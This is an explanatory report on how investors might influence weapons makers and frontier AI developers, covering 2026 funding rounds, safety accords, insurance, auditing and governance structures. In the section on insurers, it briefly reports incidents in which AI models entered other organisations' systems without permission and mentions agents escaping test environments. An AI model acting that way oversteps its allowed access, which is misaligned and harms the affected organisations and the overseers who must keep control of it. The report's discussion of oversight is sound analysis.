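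A country can rely on a weapon and still decline to profit from it, though Stoltenberg is right that the policy is awkward. The exclusion hardly endangers NATO, because the three governments pay for the weapons and other investors buy the shares that Norway won't. If the exclusion is too weak to reduce the number of warheads, it can't make Norway less safe either. The committee's more practical worry was that foreign governments might treat exclusions as political acts and retaliate. The US State Department had already criticised the Caterpillar sale.

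The proposal is now open for public comment. Realtid expects the ministry to present new rules in the spring and parliament to vote in mid-2027.

### European investors change their minds

Norway is not alone. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments and arms companies have pressed investors to fund defence, and some investors have extended this to nuclear weapons. Muñoz and Snyder describe several changes, mostly from 2025:

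- The Danish pension fund PFA and the Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar, which used to exclude all nuclear weapons makers, loosened their rules. PFA can now buy Airbus, Thales, BAE Systems and Boeing.
- The Swedish bank SEB now accepts nuclear weapons companies with headquarters in NATO countries.
- The German insurer Allianz, already a large investor in the producers, allowed them into its ESG funds.
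- Danske Bank, which never excluded the producers completely, opened its funds to more of them.
- The Belgian banks Belfius and KBC have reportedly relaxed their restrictions too.

PFA attributed its change to rising global tensions. These investors changed their policies openly, so they avoid the misleading claims that Australian courts have punished. Many other institutions have kept their exclusions. But PFA's and Länsförsäkringar's policies were among the strict ones, which suggests that precise wording does little to make an investor keep a promise it no longer believes in.

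### Why cluster munitions were easier

Both campaigns targeted a fairly clear product and a short list of companies, so those conditions don't explain why only one led to national bans on investment. With nuclear weapons, it is harder to decide which products count, because a switch or a supercomputer can have other uses, but investors still drew up workable lists.

Governments' attitudes to the weapons made a bigger difference. Belgium, Ireland and the others had given up cluster munitions or were about to, so a ban on financing them required little sacrifice and was consistent with their defence policy. But most European governments rely on American, British or French nuclear weapons for protection, so they would find it hard to make it a crime for their banks to finance those weapons.

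Moral agreement can also fade. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Norway's parties unanimously affirmed the fund's ethical aims in 2021 but now disagree about nuclear weapons. Both laws and fund policies can be reversed, but a law takes longer to undo, which gives opponents of the change more time to object.

Among the catastrophic risks, biological weapons are the most similar to cluster munitions, because a treaty bans them and they are on the European Commission's list. But a laboratory that makes a virus more transmissible to study it isn't necessarily making a weapon, so a ban on financing biological weapons may not cover some of the most dangerous research.

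### When governments buy the weapons anyway

The main objection to refusing to finance weapons is that governments, not investors, decide how many to buy. Governments spent more than $100 billion on nuclear arsenals in 2024. Some of that money goes to organisations that have no private investors who could withhold funding. Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, for example, is an American non-profit with contracts worth more than $5.1 billion for work on the Trident missile. Russia's Rostec and China's National Nuclear Corporation are state-owned.

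Governments can also replace a contractor. Pantex, the main American site for assembling nuclear weapons, has had a new operator since October 2024, a joint venture led by BWX Technologies. If investors persuaded that company to leave, the government could hire another or run the site itself.

Private money makes weapons easier to produce because contractors borrow to build factories and shipyards. A government that had to pay for everything in advance might buy fewer weapons or wait longer for them. But a government would face that choice only if most large American banks and asset managers refused to finance weapons makers, and the financing figures don't show refusals on that scale.

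The ban on cluster munitions has the same weakness, since it does not bind countries outside the treaty. According to Handicap International (2026), Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions and send them to the United States, and there are signs that the United States plans to produce new ones. Neither country is a member of the treaty. Members have destroyed all 1.5 million cluster munitions they had declared, which contained 178.5 million small explosives. Investors could not have removed these existing weapons by selling shares.

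## How much influence investors have over frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. Large technology companies provide much of their funding, and most other investors have too few votes to change what they do. Investors have the best chance of influencing a developer when it needs new money and they can attach conditions. But in 2026, the leading developers found plenty of willing investors, even after their chief executives had publicly warned about catastrophic risks.

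### Who pays for the most capable models

In March 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the title is in Singapore dollars), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank put in $30 billion each. Venture firms, asset managers, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and individual investors provided the remaining $12 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had announced the $110 billion from the three companies a month earlier, before the others joined. If all the other investors had pledged not to take part, OpenAI would still have raised about 90% of the money.

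Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but would pay $35 billion of it only if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange or achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). By the end of July, Amazon had paid in full and owned about 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed, so Amazon apparently waived or renegotiated the condition, unless the two companies agreed that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

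OpenAI's next round was smaller and depended more on financial investors. In early November, the company received about $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the round could reach $20 billion, with SoftBank, several venture firms and a group from the United Arab Emirates also taking part. OpenAI had first sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

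OpenAI needs outside money because it loses so much. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, even $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses, though the March round gave OpenAI a large cash reserve.

Its rival Anthropic is in a stronger position. On 18 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut ever, and *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that it was selling another $26 billion of shares privately. It had little immediate need for either sum. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion in total and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's prospectus.

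| Developer | Latest large fundraising | Large owners |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $11 billion in November 2026, from a round of up to $20 billion | Microsoft 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, Amazon about 5% |
| Anthropic | $81.3 billion from its listing in November 2026, plus $26 billion privately | Amazon about 11%, Alphabet nearly 10%, the seven founders about 10% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | $75 billion from SpaceX's listing in June 2026 | Elon Musk, with public shareholders and the Saudi company Humain |

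*Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the first two OpenAI stakes, which may have shrunk when OpenAI sold new shares in 2026. *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (Financial Express, 2026) gives Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic. Google and Meta also build leading models, which they fund largely from their other businesses. In China, DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion funding round in October.

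Technology companies own large stakes in their rivals. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes these stakes as hedges in case the companies' internal AI work falls behind. An investor with that motive is unlikely to sign a pledge that would let a competitor take its place.

### How much of the $3 trillion a pledge could reach

Technology companies have promised to spend far more on data centres than investors have put into AI developers. In July, The Next Web reported the total in *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. It later reported that the commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had passed $3 trillion by late October. The $3 trillion includes energy, equipment, leases of up to 30 years and some things unrelated to AI.

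A Morgan Stanley analysis of seven companies, reported in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), finds about $3 trillion in commitments that don't appear on balance sheets, on top of $770 billion in debts and leases that do. The $3 trillion consists of future bills, and nobody has yet raised most of the money to pay them.

Pledges can't affect the spending that these companies fund from their own revenue. But their total spending has started to outpace revenue. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell 91% in the second quarter from a year earlier. As companies run short of cash, they have to borrow more, and lenders can refuse or set conditions.

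The developers' money and the data centre money also overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies hold, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. So when an investor gives OpenAI $1 billion, much of it may go to Microsoft or Amazon for computing, and then into data centres. Adding up the investment, the computing payments and the data centre spending would count the same money three times. A shortage of money at the two developers would therefore also spread to companies that no pledge could reach directly.

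Lenders have the most power over smaller data centre companies, which have no advertising or shopping business to pay their bills. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two of them, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its partners can't get financing, computing capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

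Data centre loans resemble the coal loans that banks gave up with some success, but coal was a declining industry and AI is a growing one. A bank would also need to specify what it was excluding, because the same data centre can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. The bank could require the data centre's owner to rent only to developers that let outsiders test their models.

Public shareholders had little power over Anthropic's listing. Investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the company offered (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Share Price*, 2026). If investors wanted all the shares they ordered, they could have withdrawn six-sevenths of the orders and Anthropic would still have sold almost all the shares on offer. But investors often order more than they want in a popular sale, so the true surplus was probably smaller.

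### The market reaction of September 2026

In September 2026, the people running AI companies told investors that the technology might be catastrophically dangerous and should advance more slowly. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) lists the three steps in Amodei's plan:

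1. Independent evaluators get permanent access to companies' systems, like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on shared safety standards.
3. Countries cooperate on the risks.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the call, and Altman promised to give evaluators the same access.

On Monday 14 September, AI shares fell around the world. Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reported these changes during the day:

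| Share or index | Fall |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology | 1.2% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | 1.6% |
| Nvidia | 3.6% |
| Philadelphia chip index | 5.1% |
| Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make chip-making machines | 6% each |
| SoftBank | Up to 13.2% |

The biggest losers were mostly companies that sell equipment for building AI or have bet heavily on its growth. That fits a fear of lower spending better than a fear of disaster, which would hurt nearly every company. A market analyst quoted by Reuters discussed the effect of a slowdown on AI spending. High bond yields had also made investors nervous about companies with large debts, so the warnings may not explain the whole fall.

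Some investors didn't believe the warnings. Michael Burry, who bet against American housing before the 2008 crash, called them "hype and puffery" to hide slowing growth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts thought that talking about caution could make the companies more attractive to investors before they went public. These two suspicions don't fit together well, because the talk of caution lost investors money on the day of the warnings.

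The fall shows that a slowdown costs investors money even if it makes the world safer. If the teachers' pension fund from the earlier examples held $10 billion of chip shares, a 5.1% fall would cost it $510 million on paper in a day. Its trustees would see that loss in their next report, but not the disaster that a slower pace might have prevented.

Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and cited safety. Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that Altman also hinted the business wasn't ready, so safety was at most part of the reason. Altman added that OpenAI had warned its investors from the start that safety might cost them money. Anthropic, whose chief executive had started the argument, went ahead with its listing.

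Investor demand soon recovered. In early October, potential buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered their estimates after a company briefing on its finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* links the change of mood to worries about spending and new obstacles for data centres after the American midterm elections. Bad financial news and elections therefore seem to have worried investors more than a warning about extinction. Anthropic still sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and they rose 17.1% on the first day.

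None of this proves that investors would punish a company for being careful. Anthropic never asked them to pay for a unilateral slowdown. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept the evaluators but won't take the other steps in Amodei's plan unless the rest of the industry does too. A real test would be for a developer to delay a profitable model for a year while its rivals carried on, and then ask investors for more money.

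### How AI companies have kept their own promises

An investor that wants safer AI could start by demanding that developers keep the promises they have already made. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how 16 companies had carried out eight promises that the Biden administration secured from them in 2023 and 2024. These included testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

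The promises were too vague to check, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions. The three questions about model weights were whether a company describes its cybersecurity for them, has a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limits who can access them. A company got a point only if its own published documents from before the end of 2024 showed that it met the requirement. News reports and leaks did not count.

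The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company may score zero because it keeps the protections for its model weights secret, which is sensible if disclosure would help thieves. Some of the 11 companies also do little model development of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The scores therefore measure public evidence more than actual safety. The overall score also weights every question equally, so a developer gains as much by supporting education about AI as by guarding a model that could help someone make a virus. For an investor worried about catastrophe, the answers to a few of the questions are more useful than the total.

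Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be precise, suit the company making them, and include a way for the public to check them. They suggest, for example, that companies report after six months on what they have done about each promise.

The newest promises don't follow this advice. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks for four layers of protection:

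1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This is a sensible structure, and banks use something similar. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). A developer could hire a friendly auditor to check it against an easy standard. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). According to the text, the steps may one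 day become law.

Companies also revise their own safety limits. The Business Times opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model would require caution, then moved them as competition grew. An investor that relies on such a threshold should copy the current version into its contract.

### What an investor could demand, and how it would know

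The White House accord leaves gaps that an investor could fill when it negotiates a large investment. Suppose a group of funds offers a developer $10 billion. They could ask for the following:

| Demand | How the funds would know | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators have permanent access | Every quarter, the evaluators state publicly whether they had all the access they asked for | The developer could choose evaluators who ask for little |
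| The investors and the board committee choose the auditor together | The contract names the auditor and the standard | Few firms know enough to do the job, and most want more work from developers |
| No release of a model above a fixed danger threshold | The evaluators compare their results with the threshold in the contract | The developer could use the model internally without releasing it |
| Strong protection for model weights | Hired experts try to steal a decoy file and report whether they succeeded | A failed theft doesn't prove that a better thief would fail |

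Investors in a private company can learn things the public can't. A developer might refuse to publish details of its security but show them to an investor that signs a confidentiality agreement. This becomes harder once the company goes public. Shareholders generally can't trade on confidential news that is likely to move the share price, so many fund managers prefer not to receive it.

Investors also can't rely on the government's tests. In August 2026 the leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the American government review their models, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the framework's rules are secret. A government review means little to investors who don't know what would have counted as failing. Even competitors struggle to judge each other. In November, Altman questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic fully understood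 each other's safety practices, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

Getting a developer to agree to safety terms is harder. A company with orders for seven times as many shares as it is selling has no reason to accept the strictest investor's terms. OpenAI's November round, which fell short of its initial target, was a better opportunity to demand safety terms, but no investor is known to have done so.

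### Insurers, auditors and customers

Other businesses could put pressure on developers even if investors don't. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes four levers: insurance, auditing, procurement (the rules that large customers set for what they buy) and due diligence (investors' checks before they invest). All four depend on information, so the paper also calls for developers to disclose their risks in a standard form. Investors could then compare developers as they compare companies' accounts.

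They describe an investor's view of a risky AI project with a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average profit the investor expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation, or how widely the profit could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a fund invests $1 billion, expects a yearly profit of $200 million with a standard deviation of $500 million, and has a λ of 0.2. The risk-adjusted value is 200 − 0.2 × 500 = $100 million. If a safety programme cost the fund $10 million but cut the standard deviation to $400 million, the value would rise to 190 − 0.2 × 400 = $110 million, so the fund should favour the programme.

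The formula works badly for a rare catastrophe. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that wipes out the fund's $1 billion. This lowers the expected profit by $100,000 and adds about $100,000 to the standard deviation, so the risk-adjusted value falls by only about $120,000, which is the most the fund would pay to eliminate the danger. If the disaster killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, none of which the formula includes. Tomei and colleagues accept that E(X) leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

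Insurance has a similar limit, but it could reduce smaller accidents. Tomei and colleagues cite owners of commercial buildings, who replaced their roofs when their premiums rose. Suppose an AI developer wants $500 million of cover in case its agents (models that act on their own) break into other companies' computers. An insurer might charge $20 million a year, or $12 million if outside testers confirm that the agents can't escape their test environment, so the developer would save $8 million a year by passing the test.

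Insurers have some past incidents to learn from. Anthropic has reported four in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have reported incidents too. Preventing such accidents may also make a larger loss of control less likely. But if an agent did $2 trillion of damage, the insurer would pay only $500 million, so the premium can't reflect the rest. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers at once, and an insurer that covered many of them might go bankrupt. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would spread the losses among more investors but would still cover only a limited amount.

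Large customers may be able to act faster than shareholders. By March 2026, businesses provided 40% of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year. If a few hundred banks and hospitals bought only from developers with an independent audit, a developer that refused one would lose sales at once. A universal owner such as the teachers' fund owns shares in many of these customers and could ask them to require audits. The customers would care most about failures that hurt them, such as leaked records, and might not pay extra to prevent a pandemic that would mostly harm others.

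### When a company limits its investors

Some AI developers have restricted their investors instead, because they feared that pursuing profit would make them careless. OpenAI began as a non-profit. When it created a company in 2019 to raise money, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit.

A cap like this makes an extreme gamble less attractive. Suppose an investor can choose between a careful plan that is certain to return five times its money and a reckless plan that has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns ten times the money on average, twice as much as the careful one. If returns are capped at 100 times the money, that average falls to one times the money, and the investor should prefer the careful plan. The cap makes no difference to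 gambles with prizes below it.

OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' profits when it restructured in 2025, and gave them ordinary shares. SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring, which is a clear case of an investor using a funding condition to change how an AI developer works. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and appoints its board. The Foundation's shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

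Anthropic limits its investors' votes instead of their profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains how its main classes of shares divide control:

- The public buys shares with one vote each, which together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters.
- The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries the other 50.1%.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five independent trustees, holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

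Amazon and Alphabet together own about a fifth of Anthropic, but their shares are non-voting and don't give them control. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the founders' decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

This arrangement could help Anthropic delay a dangerous model when its shareholders want the revenue. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety. The founders' majority also protects them from shareholders who want more caution. Even if the venture fund with the AI pledge bought $20 million of these shares and persuaded every other public investor to vote with it, the founders would still outvote them.

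Some Meta shareholders spotted a real problem but couldn't make the company act. For years they raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and management resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

Formal control may also fail in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the board, and its offer to hire the staff gave it more influence than a vote would have.

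### Should safety-minded investors stay out or buy in?

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. He was also one of Anthropic's first investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). Tallinn has said he makes such investments to displace money from people who care less about safety and to have a voice inside the company.

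In 2017 Holden Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to influence its approach to safety. The influence that came with the seat ended when Karnofsky left in 2021. OpenAI has since dropped its profit cap. Nobody can tell whether it would have been less careful without the grant.

Kemp and colleagues' Financial Hippocratic Oath would rule out buying new shares in a developer that the investor considers reckless. Coxon made a similar choice as an employee by leaving Anthropic and calling for a pause. People who stay out avoid a conflict of interest. An investor with $1 billion of Anthropic's shares made $171 million on the first day of trading, and would find it hard to then campaign for rules that might halve the share price.

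Investing in frontier AI companies can also raise money for safety work. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Their combined stake was worth about $150 billion at the listing price, so the gifts would be worth about $120 billion. Much of that could pay for research that governments neglect. But the charities that receive these gifts would be richer if Anthropic grew faster, so they might hesitate to support a slowdown.

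For the public listing, it barely mattered which side was right. Other buyers were ready to take the shares of any investor that stayed out, and those who bought in became a permanent minority. The economists' case for voice over exit assumes that shareholders can win a vote, which they can't do here. The choice matters much more when a company is young and has little money, because one investor may supply a large part of a funding round and negotiate who will control the company later. An investor that buys in at that stage to gain influence should get its rights in writing, because the founder's goodwill may not last once richer investors arrive.

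### What an investor campaign would need

Kemp and colleagues argue that investor campaigns work best under four conditions. There should be an obvious villain who contributes to the risk on purpose, a better alternative for people's money, a well-organised campaign, and investors with real leverage over the companies. They rated six risks on these conditions. Their ratings for biotechnology and AI, which they published in 2024, need some updating:

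| Condition | Biotechnology, 2024 | Advanced AI, 2024 | AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious villain | Mixed | Mixed | Public alarm has grown, but the leading companies have joined in the warnings |
| Better alternative for the money | Yes | Mixed | Still mixed, since Anthropic presents itself as the safer choice but builds some of the most powerful models |
| Existing campaign | No | No | A first campaign, about profits |
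| Investor leverage | Medium | Medium | Higher over developers that lose money, low over those with plenty of cash |

In biology the "villains" include states and terrorists who sought biological weapons, but researchers who hope to prevent pandemics also run many risky experiments. The alternatives, such as vaccine factories and disease surveillance, are clearer. The conditions aren't strict requirements, since the campaign against nuclear weapons has persuaded many investors without offering a profitable alternative.

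The new campaign comes from SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds in the United States. According to its *Artificial Intelligence*, the group has filed shareholder proposals asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose how much revenue their AI products bring in and how much they need to justify their spending. The group mentions that AI may pose existential risks, but these proposals don't cover those risks. If the figures were poor, shareholders might press for less spending, which would slow AI down, but they might equally press the companies to release products sooner. Investors have not yet campaigned over the catastrophic risks of AI on the scale of the nuclear or fossil fuel campaigns.

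Such a campaign would have to decide whether to persuade developers or give up on them. Kemp and colleagues suggest looking at whether a company is able and willing to change, how long people have tried to persuade it, and how much it depends on its reputation with customers and skilled staff. AI developers depend heavily on scarce researchers, and a founder who controls the votes can change course quickly once convinced.

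Ability to change is the hardest test for frontier AI companies to meet. An arms company can survive without its nuclear contracts. But Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that is the most dangerous part of its work, investors are asking the company to give up its main strategy. Kemp and colleagues would then turn to other tactics, such as selling the shares or lobbying governments for regulation. They also suggest buying a harmful company to change it, but at $1.5 trillion Anthropic is too expensive. Lobbying looks more promising, because Amodei has said that some cooperation between developers would need an exemption from competition law, and large investors could publicly support one.

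Kemp and colleagues propose a watchlist for dual-use technology, which can do both great good and great harm. An AI developer might go on such a list if it released a powerful model without an outside test, or if its evaluators said it had denied them access. Investors could then ask for an explanation and set a deadline before deciding whether to sell. The asset manager Legal & General gave companies two years' warning before it sold their shares. That is too long in AI, where a developer may release several new models in two years, so a useful deadline would fall before the next release.
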